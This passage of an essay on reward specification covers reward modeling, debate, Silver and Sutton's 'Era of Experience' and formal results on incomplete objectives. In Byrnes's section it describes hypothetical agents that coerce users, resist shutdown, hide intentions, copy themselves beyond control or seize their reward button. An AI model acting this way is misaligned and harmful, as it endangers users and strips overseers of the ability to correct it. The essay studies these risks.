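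Leike and colleagues propose learning the reward from the user's feedback, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and extending this to tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate unaided. Programs trained in earlier rounds would help the person judge later ones. The plan assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They admit exceptions to the second assumption, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it unless the program also has to explain itself.

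The paper also argues that a suitable reward must exist whenever acceptable behavior is possible. This is very weak reassurance, since a reward can exist without anyone knowing how to write it or teach it. The paper doesn't claim otherwise, and it says outright that the approach might fail. AlphaZero therefore doesn't seem to have made the researchers complacent.

### Debate, a game built for questions without a winner

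Six months earlier, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues had looked at board games differently. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes turning a question that no program can score into what is, in effect, a two-player game. Two AI systems, each trained to win, take turns arguing for different answers, and a person reads the exchange and decides which made the better case.

| | Go | Debate |
|---|---|---|
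| A move | Placing a stone | Making a statement |
| Referee | A program that scores the board | A person who reads the exchange |
| Reward | +1 for the winner, -1 for the loser | +1 for the winner, -1 for the loser |

Suppose the question is whether a 60-page lease allows the tenant to sublet. A judge who doesn't have time to read it all could still follow an argument in which one side cites a clause and the other points to an exception on the next page, because the judge needs to check only those passages.

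Debate keeps much of what made self-play work, since each system meets an opponent of its own strength and every exchange ends with a winner. But it can't keep the exact scoring. A routine that scores a Go board can't be persuaded, whereas in debate the +1 goes to whichever side persuades the judge. Persuading the judge is a good proxy for being right only if, between equally skilled debaters, a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. This seems likely for the lease, but it is less clear for a question whose answer depends on many small judgements, where an honest debater may have no single passage to point to.

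Irving and colleagues took a training method from board games, but they had to design the contest themselves. They would have had no reason to do so if they had thought that ordinary questions already had a way to decide a winner.

### How many people were giving these warnings?

One objection is that the warnings came from a handful of people, and the author lists support it. Each of the six works from 2016 to 2018 described here has Amodei or Jan Leike as an author, and the human-preferences paper has both. Christiano co-wrote that paper, *Concrete Problems* and the debate proposal. Four of the six people who wrote the reward-modeling paper had also worked on the gridworlds paper.

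In "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017), Leike and colleagues called AI safety a "nascent field" that had yet to agree on its research problems. Researchers could already use several collections of environments, such as the Arcade Learning Environment and OpenAI Gym, to test how well a program maximizes a given reward. According to the paper, nobody had yet built a comprehensive collection for safety problems.

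In the reward-modeling paper, Leike and colleagues cite work from a wider circle of researchers. They trace informal discussion of the problem to Wiener's 1960 essay, among others. They also list ways people can convey what they want to a learning program, including demonstrations (from 1998 onward), feedback on the value of actions (2009) and preferences between stretches of behavior (2012). A method for learning a reward from people would have had little appeal if writing one by hand had seemed easy, though some of the researchers behind these methods may simply have wanted programs to learn faster. Irpan, whose post the paper also cites, worked on robotics, and Daumé worked on language.

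A paper's reference list shows what its authors had read, but it doesn't show who read the paper itself. A count of later citations would be only a little better, since a researcher can cite *Concrete Problems* in an introduction and keep using whatever reward is readily available.

The group was small, but it included Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg is an author of the human-preferences, gridworlds and reward-modeling papers. Through these papers, the company that built AlphaGo published the observation that real tasks lack the kind of reward AlphaGo had, so at least some of its leaders understood the difference very well.

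The claim that nobody who worked on rewards needed to learn how hard they are to specify is easier to defend than it sounds, because people tend to take up reward design when they already think it is hard. Their opinions are therefore a poor guide to everyone else's. Most reinforcement-learning researchers took a reward as given and worked on the learning. If board games misled anyone, it was probably some of these researchers, and evidence of that has to come from surveys and from the rewards they chose.

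## The view that any measurable outcome can take the place of winning

David Silver and Richard Sutton drew a more hopeful lesson from the Go programs. Silver had a central part in AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and Sutton co-wrote the standard reinforcement-learning textbook. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the world is full of measurements, such as exam results and heart rates, that could serve as rewards for other tasks, as winning did for Go. They think the approach used in the games was right and that researchers gave up on it too soon.

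### One reward, many abilities

Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton had set out the theory four years earlier in *Reward is enough* (2021), the paper behind McGill University's lecture slides. They call anything that acts and learns an agent, whether it is an animal or a program. They hypothesize that perception, language, social skill and every other part of intelligence serve the single purpose of collecting reward in the agent's surroundings.

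Silver and his co-authors use Go as their main example. Earlier researchers had divided the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, given each part its own objective, and then struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero's designers rewarded only the result, and the program learned all the parts as one skill. Silver and his co-authors conjecture that the same would happen on a larger scale in an environment as rich as the natural world, but they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

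The boldest example in "Reward is enough" is an agent that gets +1 each time it picks up a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognize pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand the tides and persuade people to help. Later it might quarry stone, invent machinery or found a company. "Reward is enough" concludes that intelligence may emerge under almost any reward, because pursuing even a trivial goal in a complicated world requires many abilities. Slides from McGill University give a different title, "Interaction + Goals are enough", which fits this example better because the agent learns mostly from the tides, the people and the machinery.

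The pebble example concerns what an agent would be able to do, not whether anyone would like the result. A designer who wanted only a jar of pebbles would be appalled to get a quarry. The paper separates these two questions. It distinguishes its hypothesis, in a footnote, from the older idea that rewards can express any goal, and it suggests feedback from people for fuzzy goals. But someone who remembered only that almost any reward will do, and took that as advice on choosing one, would make the mistake that critics of board games worry about.

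Silver and Sutton want to supply objectives for tasks that seem to have none. Demis Hassabis's advice is more cautious. In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, he recommended choosing problems that have a clear objective to optimize. This amounts to leaving open-ended tasks alone for now, so a researcher could follow his advice and still agree with every warning about those tasks.

### Tasting the cake

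Silver and Sutton begin by criticizing how companies train language models. In RLHF, a rater reads an answer and decides whether it is good before anyone has acted on it. They call this prejudgement, and they think it limits performance because an agent can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, illustrates the point with Move 37 in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). He recalls that the experts commenting on the game were sure the move was a mistake. Raters with the same training would probably have marked it down.

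Silver and Sutton instead propose grounded rewards, which come from the measured consequences of an action. A person who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward, whereas an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is prejudging. A human can therefore still supply the reward, as long as they do so after the consequences occur. Other grounded rewards need no human opinion, such as the tensile strength of a new material or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Silver and Sutton list more than twenty candidates, including profit, sales, energy consumption and likes.

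Grounding a reward in a measured outcome removes the error caused by a rater's mistaken forecast, but the outcome may not be what the designers want. A Spanish exam result is grounded, yet a tutor could raise it by drilling a student on past papers until she passes, even if she still can't order lunch in Spanish. In Go, winning is both the measured outcome and the goal, so a designer who replaces it with another grounded signal needs to find one that also measures what she wants.

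### Why the game programs stayed in their games

When agents learned mainly in simulators, they mastered backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft and many other tasks, each with a clear reward. But Silver and Sutton concede that these agents "did not leap the gap" to reality. They describe the gap as one between closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward and open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined. Silver, who helped build AlphaGo, is drawing almost the same contrast here as Daumé and Irpan did.

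Researchers then trained programs on large collections of human writing, and these programs could attempt almost any task. Silver and Sutton think this change had a drawback, since AlphaZero had found new strategies for itself and a program that learns from human writing has much less scope to do so.

They give several reasons why agents might now cross the gap. Agents have begun to act outside simulators, for example by operating a computer through the same screen and controls a person uses. Reinforcement learning has also started to work on open-ended reasoning, and their examples include AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system. Finally, a designer could base an agent's reward on any measurement the world provides.

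The first two reasons concern acting and learning, and neither makes a reward easier to specify. AlphaProof learned by interacting with a formal proof system, which checks results as strictly as a Go program does. Only the last reason is about rewards, and the essay proposes it without experimental support.

### A reward with two levels

An agent that pursued one measurement forever would be of little use to people with changing goals, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge. They sketch a way for the user to steer:

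1. The designers connect the agent to many measurements, such as the heart rate, sleep and steps that a wearable device records.
2. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as "improve my fitness".
3. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, selects the measurements that matter for this goal, and combines them into one number, the reward.
4. The agent learns by trial and error to raise that number, without asking the user about every action.
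5. Now and then the user reports how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts the network and so changes the combination.

In this approach, called bi-level optimization, the upper level optimizes for the user's satisfaction and the lower level optimizes the measurements. It is attractive because a little human feedback can direct a great deal of learning. On a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, Silver described how the combination of measurements might change. The system could start with resting heart rate, then also take anxiety into account when the user objected that she cared about that too.

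The essay gives no formula, so the formula and all the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the network produces this weighted sum:

reward = (80 - resting heart rate) + 5 × hours of sleep + 2 × thousands of steps

| Plan | Resting heart rate | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present habits | 70 | 7 | 6 | 57 |
| Moderate exercise | 64 | 7.5 | 10 | 73.5 |
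| Extreme plan | 62 | 9.5 | 30 | 125.5 |

Under the extreme plan, the user walks 30,000 steps a day on a sore shin and takes a sedative every night. The reward more than doubles, although she is heading for a stress fracture. The sum includes no measure of pain, injury or reliance on sedatives, so the agent has no reason to choose moderate exercise.

The upper level is meant to correct this. The user complains, and the network starts subtracting 10 points for each point of pain she reports on a scale from 0 to 10. With a pain score of 8, the extreme plan drops to 45.5. Moderate exercise, with a pain score of 1, gets 63.5, so the agent switches to it, and the scheme works here as Silver and Sutton intend.

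But the agent could also recommend strong painkillers. If the user keeps walking on the injured leg and reports a pain score of only 1, the extreme plan gets 115.5 and again ranks highest. Another round of feedback could correct this too, if the user finds out about the fracture and can still get the agent to act on it.

The network that combines the measurements is also a kind of reward model, since it learns from people's reactions, so Karpathy's worry about accidental high scores applies to it too.

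### Byrnes on forced cardio

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents that are more like MuZero than language models, but he doesn't believe that feedback will make their rewards safe.

His version of the fitness example is more violent. The agent could force the user to do cardio training forever, under threat of death, and stop her from switching the agent off. It could also attach her step tracker to a paint shaker. If she asked for help learning Spanish over five years, the agent might steal money in case it was useful, or bribe whoever marks the exam. If her feedback counts toward the reward, the agent might force her to give good feedback.

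Byrnes expected the reply that the two-level scheme would adjust the reward before things went that far. He says the description of the scheme is vague and he may have misread it, but he pictures an upper level that sets the weights on a hundred measurements. He argues that if every setting in this "100-dimensional snake pit" would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help.

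Byrnes's claim depends heavily on the word "every", which he defends with examples but no proof. The claim is hard to believe for an agent that can only make suggestions, because a user can refuse to walk 30,000 steps, and many different weightings would then give her tolerable advice. It is easier to believe for an agent that can overrule her, because almost any sum of measurements can be increased in some extreme way.

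Byrnes accepts that power makes the difference. Designers now deal with bad rewards through what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop", in which they train the agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, change something and try again. With the boat in CoastRunners, for instance, they might reward waypoints along the course. He expects this to work for quite a while and make people a lot of money, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction. An agent pursuing something its designers don't want would then treat their intervention as an obstacle, and might hide its intentions until they could no longer intervene.

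Byrnes also thinks an agent could go wrong even with a good reward. Agents of this type choose plans using a learned estimate of value, which the reward corrects only after they have acted. When AlphaZero overrated a position in training, it lost a game and had millions of others to learn from. If an agent overrates a plan to copy itself beyond its developers' control, the correction may come too late. Byrnes calls this failure goal misgeneralization, and his clearest example is that many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. They act on their learned estimate of the drug's value, even though it would be very rewarding if they took it.

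A commenter on the post suggested that companies would have to solve specification gaming anyway, because agents that write convincing but faulty papers and code won't become very capable. Byrnes replied that a person with a reward button could get around the difficulty. For example, she could ask the agent to earn a billion dollars and press the button only after the money had reached her account and passed a waiting period and an audit. The agent would have to learn from very infrequent rewards, which he expects researchers to achieve. The method would then work until the agent could seize the button.

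Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that a measurable outcome could replace winning for the purpose of making an agent capable, but he disputes that such an agent would be safe. His agreement doesn't extend to work whose quality people can't judge even afterwards, such as research on how to make AI systems pursue the right goals. Experts there have disagreed for years, so some of them must have found a wrong argument convincing.

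### What Silver and Sutton have answered

Silver had responded to a milder form of the objection on the podcast. The host, Hannah Fry, pointed out that a program told to minimize someone's resting heart rate could bring it down to zero. Silver replied that people would give feedback when they began to feel uncomfortable. In the remarks that Byrnes quotes, Silver discusses a well-known thought experiment in which an AI system paves over the world with paperclips because somebody asked for as many as possible. He said that a system whose overall goal was to support human well-being would detect people's distress and change its combination of measurements long before that. He added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and called for an enormous amount of research.

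Silver and Sutton give the same answer in their essay, writing that designers can often correct a bad reward step by step, just as people set goals for each other and revise them when somebody games them. They say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and concede that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

The comparison with human goals may make the scheme look safer than it is. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens a reward to a contract, and economists have long known that a contract can't cover every situation. Contracts work anyway because people take into account that their community regards some actions as wrong, even when the contract doesn't mention them. A personal trainer who gets a bonus for her clients' step counts doesn't normally drug them to raise the counts. According to the paper, developers would need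 to build technical tools that let an AI system take such norms into account, and they should treat badly specified rewards as a fundamental problem rather than poor engineering. Users in Silver and Sutton's scheme could teach the system some of these norms by complaining, but people usually complain after the system has done something wrong.

Byrnes replies to Silver that any signal of distress or happiness gives the agent another target to manipulate. He asks Silver to write the reward down as pseudocode so others can look for ways to game it.

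Sutton replied on X, and on April 25 Byrnes added a link to the exchange without quoting from it. Byrnes does quote a talk in which Sutton asked why people already worry about AIs that "don't even exist yet", and whether people project the threat onto them. That question is about people's attitudes and doesn't address the fitness example. Byrnes points out that the essay itself reasons at length about AIs that don't exist yet, so it would be inconsistent to object when he does the same.

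### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

So far, both sides have argued mostly from examples. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to make parts of the dispute more exact.

In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so after a certain point a gain in one attribute requires a loss in another. The person can include only J of the attributes in the robot's objective, where J is smaller than L. The robot then increases this incomplete objective as far as it can, and the objective is its only connection to what the person wants.

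Their example is a service that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so true utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible course, with an invented starting point and the added assumption that no attribute can fall below zero.

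| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in true utility in their own run of the example, and users ended up worse off whichever two attributes the designers rewarded.

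Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If diversity, for example, were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed screen space to increase revenue, so it would not yet have reached the highest proxy reward.

Their second theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however low, maximizing an incomplete objective will eventually bring utility down to that level or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. Steadily diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to meet this requirement, given a few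 technical conditions. Without compactness, the loss is no longer certain for at least one incomplete objective.

The theorems don't apply to Go because its designers cared about only one attribute, winning, and rewarded it. The fitness user cares about her shin, her free time and much else besides heart rate, sleep and steps. Adding more signals doesn't remove the problem if they still leave out something that matters to her and can get much worse. This supports Byrnes against the idea that plenty of measurements will make up for the lack of a true objective.

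However, the theorems don't show that incomplete rewards are useless, because they describe a robot that optimizes without limit. In the table, the first half of the process was good for everyone. The theorems also assume that the robot perfectly measures the attributes it knows about. Attaching a step tracker to a paint shaker is a separate failure, in which the designers included exercise but measured it badly.

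### When changing the objective helps

Silver and Sutton don't propose a fixed reward, so the paper's results on updating the objective are a closer test of their scheme. In this version of the model, the person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals, and each time she can leave the objective alone, replace it or switch the robot off.

This is not enough by itself, because a robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. In the worst case, the person's best choice is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which may reduce an omitted attribute only when doing so allows an increase in the objective.

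The person should then reward the attributes she cares about most in the current state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is true utility, C is resource use and sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. The formula gives the extra utility from devoting slightly more resources to that attribute. In the recommendation example, it equals 1/(2sᵢ).

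At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/4 = 0.25, while diversity and well-being each have 1/12 = 0.083, so the designers were right to reward revenue and engagement. Halfway through, all four sensitivities are 0.1. The robot should stop there, because no change of priorities can improve the outcome. If it continues until revenue and engagement reach 6, diversity and well-being fall to about 3.7. The sensitivity of diversity and well-being is then about 0.13, compared with 0.083 for revenue and engagement, so the designers should reward diversity and well-being instead.

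The third theorem is that, close enough to the current state, every efficient step that increases an objective chosen in this way also increases true utility. The person can repeat the process to keep increasing true utility until the best attribute she leaves out is as sensitive as those she includes. The robot must move slowly enough to stay within the safe region between updates.

This result supports Silver and Sutton, since it proves that an incomplete reward can work if somebody keeps correcting it. But the person in the model knows more than their user does. She can see all the attributes, including those she left out of the reward, and can tell which matters most at the moment. A user who reports that her satisfaction is 4 out of 10 gives the network much less information, and she may not learn of a fracture until the network has moved far outside the safe region.

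Silver and Sutton observe that learning from the physical world takes time, because nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, and they see this as a natural brake. This delay would give people longer to react to an agent that designs drugs, but it would not slow down one that trades shares or writes software.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the robot not hinder the person from changing its objective, which they assume rather than derive. Silver expects the agent to respond to people's distress, while Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to prevent people from correcting it. The theorems are consistent with both expectations, so deciding between them would require evidence about how capable agents behave when people try to change their goals.

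Another approach in the paper avoids the need for constant correction. If the robot keeps every attribute left out of the objective exactly as it was, any gain in the objective is a real gain. Combined with regular updates to the objective, this leads to the best state that resources allow. But the robot would have to protect things that nobody had listed, which was already the difficulty with the vase in *Concrete Problems*.

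### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. A person familiar with his thinking told Kahn that it would try to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April, investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. By September the company had hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

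The venture-capital firm Sequoia, which has a financial interest in the company's success, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The agent will learn from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it", progressing from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. It will not imitate people or begin by learning from human text, as language models do.

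A built world is a simulation, which makes several of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's requirements easier to meet. The designers can inspect every variable, pause the agent at any time and start again after a disaster. They can also let it practise for far longer than any robot could in a real kitchen.

In a simulation, somebody has to decide what earns the reward, and the consequences are only as realistic as the designers make them. A simulated patient can report pain only if a programmer thought to include it. Silver and Sutton's essay recommended rewards from the real world partly because agents trained in simulators had not coped with ill-defined goals. Ineffable's agent will also have to cope with such goals if it is to be useful outside the world its designers build.

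## What researchers believed, and how they wrote rewards

If board games made anyone overconfident about writing rewards, the people who built the game-playing programs are obvious candidates. Between 2017 and 2020 they speculated in papers and announcements about uses beyond board games, and interviewers later asked them directly about rewards. Most other researchers left no such record, so evidence of their beliefs has to come from surveys or from how they wrote rewards when a task didn't supply one.

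### What the programs' designers promised

The AlphaGo Zero team made one of the broadest claims. In the paper's conclusion, Silver and colleagues wrote that pure reinforcement learning is feasible "even in the most challenging of domains", without human examples and with no knowledge beyond the basic rules. Their introduction explains that by "challenging" they meant problems like Go, where a player must look ahead precisely through an enormous number of possibilities, rather than every hard task. Go is extremely hard in that sense, but its reward is one of the easiest to write.

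They wanted to do without human examples because expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and because a program trained on it may never get better than the experts. They wrote that a program that learns from its own experience could work in fields where human expertise is lacking. Such a program can learn without expert examples, but it still needs a reward. A field with few experts to imitate may also have few people who can tell a good result from a bad one.

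In the announcement, Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would apply to "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy consumption and the search for new materials. They didn't define "structured" or suggest a reward for any of the three. Researchers can compare a predicted protein shape with one measured in a laboratory. A meter can measure a building's energy use, though a program could lower the reading by underheating the building. A new material might have to be strong, cheap and safe to make, and somebody has to decide how much strength is worth giving up for a lower price.

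Hassabis also told reporters that learning from a blank slate was crucial to using AlphaGo outside the lab, according to Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017). Here, a blank slate meant that the system learned without human games, though it was still given the rule for who wins.

The claim made for AlphaZero became narrower between the preprint and the journal version. In the abstract of the December 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues wrote that their algorithm could achieve superhuman performance "in many challenging domains". In the journal version a year later, they changed "domains" to "games" and ended by hoping for a system that could learn to master any game. They didn't explain the change, and a referee may have asked for it. The later wording better fits an experiment on three board games.

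The announcement that came with the journal version was fairly cautious too. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested that the algorithm might master any game of perfect information, where players can see everything relevant. They added that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly, and called this a major challenge for real-world use. This warning about the gap between games and the world concerned learning rather than specifying a reward.

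Planning programs needed the rules or an accurate simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who designed MuZero, wrote that this prevented such programs from being used directly in "robotics, industrial control, or intelligent assistants". MuZero learns its own model of how its surroundings respond, so they thought it might be useful for tasks that have no perfect simulator.

An intelligent assistant lacks a ready-made reward as well as a simulator. Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a family holiday. A program like MuZero could perhaps learn how airlines and hotels respond to its requests. But to train it, someone would also have to score the holiday, accounting for the price, the 5 a.m. flight and the grandmother who can't manage stairs. In the paper's equations, this score is simply the "observed reward".

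Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) make the same omission in *MuZero*, the announcement a year later. They say the program's rewards come from the environment and mention robotics and industrial systems as possible uses, but they don't say that an engineer would have to build the scoring for those uses first.

| Publication | Possible uses | Obstacle the designers named |
|---|---|---|
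| AlphaGo Zero announcement, October 2017 | Protein folding, energy use, new materials | Costly, unreliable or missing human knowledge |
| AlphaZero preprint, December 2017 | "Many challenging domains" | Programs tuned by hand for one game |
| AlphaZero announcement, December 2018 | Complex scientific problems | Programs that fail when a task changes slightly |
| MuZero paper, November 2019 | Robotics, industrial control, assistants | No accurate simulator |
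| MuZero announcement, December 2020 | Robotics, industrial systems | Unknown rules |

None of the three announcements mentions writing the reward as an obstacle. This is some evidence that the writers weren't focused on the problem, but only weak evidence that they thought it was easy, because people announcing a result usually talk about that result, and most of the obstacles in the table are ones the new program had just overcome or reduced. DeepMind also published its paper on reward modeling in November 2018, a month before the AlphaZero announcement, so readers who followed all the company's research could have learned there that writing the reward can be an obstacle.

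Other readers might well have concluded, wrongly, that MuZero didn't need anyone to specify a reward. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules* described MuZero's learning method as ideal for "problems that can't be specified easily", which it said are common in the messy real world. Somebody still has to specify the rewards MuZero learns from, such as the one for checkmate, which the article had just described.

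VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind repurposed its AlphaGo AI* was more careful. It limited AlphaZero's promise to problems with clear rules and objectives, and gave designing medicines as an example. But a drug has to meet several objectives at once, and these can conflict. A molecule that binds more tightly to its target may be more toxic or harder to make. Both articles show how a journalist could get the wrong impression from these programs, but journalists weren't writing the rewards.

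### Silver's answers in 2020 and 2022

In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded shortly before the pandemic, Fridman asked David Silver what to do when people don't know how to specify the reward. Fridman wondered whether a system might discover its own, since humans don't seem to pursue any single reward.

Silver replied that a system may well invent motivations and subgoals for itself, but only to serve an ultimate goal that people can measure it against. People pick up an object, for instance, because they expect doing so to lead to something else. He declined to say whether humans have one overall goal, but said that anyone trying to build intelligence needs a well-defined problem and that going without one is "like an admission of defeat".

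This answer emphasizes having a clear goal but doesn't say how to get one. Someone might talk this way because they thought goals were easy to state, or because they thought goals were hard to state and had decided to work only on problems that already had them. Silver had chosen Go for his doctorate in the early 2000s, when the best programs were losing to children despite enormous handicaps, and he had spent much of his career on a problem where stating the goal was the easy part.

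Elsewhere in the interview, Silver said of MuZero that nobody gives people the rules of the world, so a program has to work them out by playing until "someone says, you know, win or loss". In a board game, the rules determine that result. Fridman also asked whether self-play might one day be used in robots and driverless cars. Silver said he hoped such ideas would spread to all kinds of fields, and cited two outside teams that had already adapted AlphaZero, one for planning chemical syntheses and the other for quantum computing. He didn't discuss what would count as winning for a car.

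Two years later, his colleague Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, put the problem to him more sharply in a February 2022 episode of the company's podcast, excerpted in *DeepMind* (2022). She said she usually asks where the reward is supposed to come from. She added that rewards are hard to design, and that it is hard to imagine a single one so all-consuming that it would drive a system to learn everything else.

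Hannah Fry, the host, passed this on to Silver, who thought the question "slightly off the mark". He repeated the hypothesis of "Reward is enough" that almost any reward might be enough in a sufficiently complex environment. He said some future systems could control satellites and others could sail boats or play chess, and each would develop the abilities its goal required.

Silver's two answers are compatible. In 2020 he said that a system needs a definite goal, and in 2022 he said that many different goals would make it intelligent. But Silver dealt with only one of the two problems Hadsell had raised. If almost any reward produces intelligence, nobody has to find an all-consuming one. A robotics team still has to find a reward that makes the robot load the dishwasher without chipping the plates.

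This is probably the closest any of the programs' designers came to the attitude that critics worry about. One reader of the excerpts thought Silver seemed to favor creating general intelligence regardless of its goals. His words allow a more charitable reading, since he was talking about how intelligence might emerge, and in 2025 he did discuss what people would want from it.

His colleagues did not all share his view. Hadsell, who ran robotics at the company that built AlphaGo, considered rewards hard to design. In another episode, a month later, Hassabis spoke as if the reward for an open-ended task would take more than one line of code. He said that any goal given to an AI system is in effect an incentive, and that as systems become more general, the goal starts to look like a system of values. If the goal is to keep humans happy, he asked, which humans, and what does happiness mean?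 He expected to need help from philosophers, psychologists and sociologists.

### What a survey could add

Silver, Hadsell and Hassabis are unusually prominent people from one company. A survey can reach researchers who never gave an interview about rewards. In 2016, within months of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, AI Impacts first asked machine-learning researchers about Russell's argument that a very capable machine with a misstated objective could be dangerous. The question was part of a survey about the future of their field, and AI Impacts has asked about the argument again since.

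If a large share of respondents call this an important problem, it is hard to claim that the field as a whole thought objectives needed no special attention. That result would be weaker evidence about the rewards respondents write. Russell's argument concerns highly capable machines, and a researcher could agree with it and still expect to write a reward for a warehouse robot in an afternoon. Asking respondents how hard the problem is would be more relevant here than asking how important it is.

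The survey also began after AlphaGo's match, so it has no record of what researchers thought before and can't show that the match changed anybody's mind. The 2016 round was too early to pick up any effect of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, which learned from the game's result alone and so are better evidence that the result is all a designer needs. By the later rounds, many respondents had seen language models trained on human feedback, which could have changed their opinions of objectives. Any change in the question's wording would make the rounds even harder to compare.

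A survey to test for overconfidence would need predictions that could turn out wrong. For instance, researchers could write a reward for a task and estimate how likely this first attempt is to produce acceptable behavior. Somebody could then train programs on those rewards and compare the share that behaved acceptably with the estimates.

### When the task didn't come with a reward

The rewards researchers write may reveal more about their beliefs than their statements do, but many researchers have never had to write one. In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) observes that reward specification "is not a problem that all RL researchers have faced". Most of them test their methods on established benchmarks, where the reward is already defined. Roy's thesis is about cases where it is not, such as designing drug molecules. For that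 task, he trained a program to explore different trade-offs among several objectives, because no single score could represent them all.

Robotics researchers face the problem of specifying a reward early. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ibarz, Tan and colleagues review several years of work, much of it their own and most of it at Google. They point out that a robot, unlike a program playing a video game, doesn't receive a suitable score to use as a reward. They call reward specification a major challenge for robots that learn from camera images.

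If a robot has only images to learn from, its reward has to be computed from images too. An engineer can write a separate vision program that recognizes, say, a closed door, but the point of learning from images was to avoid writing such programs by hand. The alternative is to fit the laboratory with sensors. In one experiment, a robot had to put a red block into a shape-sorting cube, and during training it held the cube in its other hand. The training program always had the hole's exact position as a result, but nobody will have set up an ordinary home that way.

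Another approach that Ibarz and colleagues describe, called visual foresight, avoids writing a reward for each task:

1. The robot pushes and grasps objects without supervision and records what its camera sees. This stage uses no reward.
2. A neural network learns from the recordings to predict the images that will follow a given series of actions.
3. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as an apple on a plate.
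4. The robot searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to that picture.

Robots have used this method to rearrange objects and fold shorts. A picture is much easier to supply than a formula, but the designers still have to define "closest". Suppose they count the pixels that differ from the goal picture. An apple lying beside the plate might change 300 pixels, and a robot arm left in view might change 800 (these numbers are invented). The robot would then move its arm out of view even if that meant leaving the apple in the wrong place. Ibarz and colleagues report that the search can exploit inaccuracies in both the reward and the predictions, which makes the robot's performance inconsistent.

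These researchers were clearly not complacent, but by 2020 they had worked on robots for years and had many chances to learn from failure. Their review is therefore poor evidence of what people expect when they have just read about AlphaZero and are about to write their first reward.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, applies a set of checks to published rewards from research on self-driving cars. Some faults can be found with arithmetic alone. An invented example is a reward of +1 for every kilometer driven and -100 for a crash. A car that crashes once every 150 kilometers would score 150 - 100 = 50 over that distance, which is higher than the 0 a parked car would score. The break-even point is one crash every 100 kilometers, which for many commuters would mean a couple of crashes a week.

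The designer of this reward may have done the division and still picked 100, knowing it was too low for a real road, because it let the car learn to drive at all. With a penalty of 1,000,000, the car would have to drive a million kilometers between crashes to do better than staying parked. An untrained program crashes constantly, so it would probably learn never to move. Irpan described this same conflict between a reward the program can learn from and one it can't game.

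An auditor can get some idea of whether a team trusted its reward from the rest of the paper. A team that reports crashes per kilometer separately from the reward did not fully trust the reward to measure good driving. If the only evidence of success is that the reward went up, it is hard to tell whether the team trusted the reward or didn't think about it.

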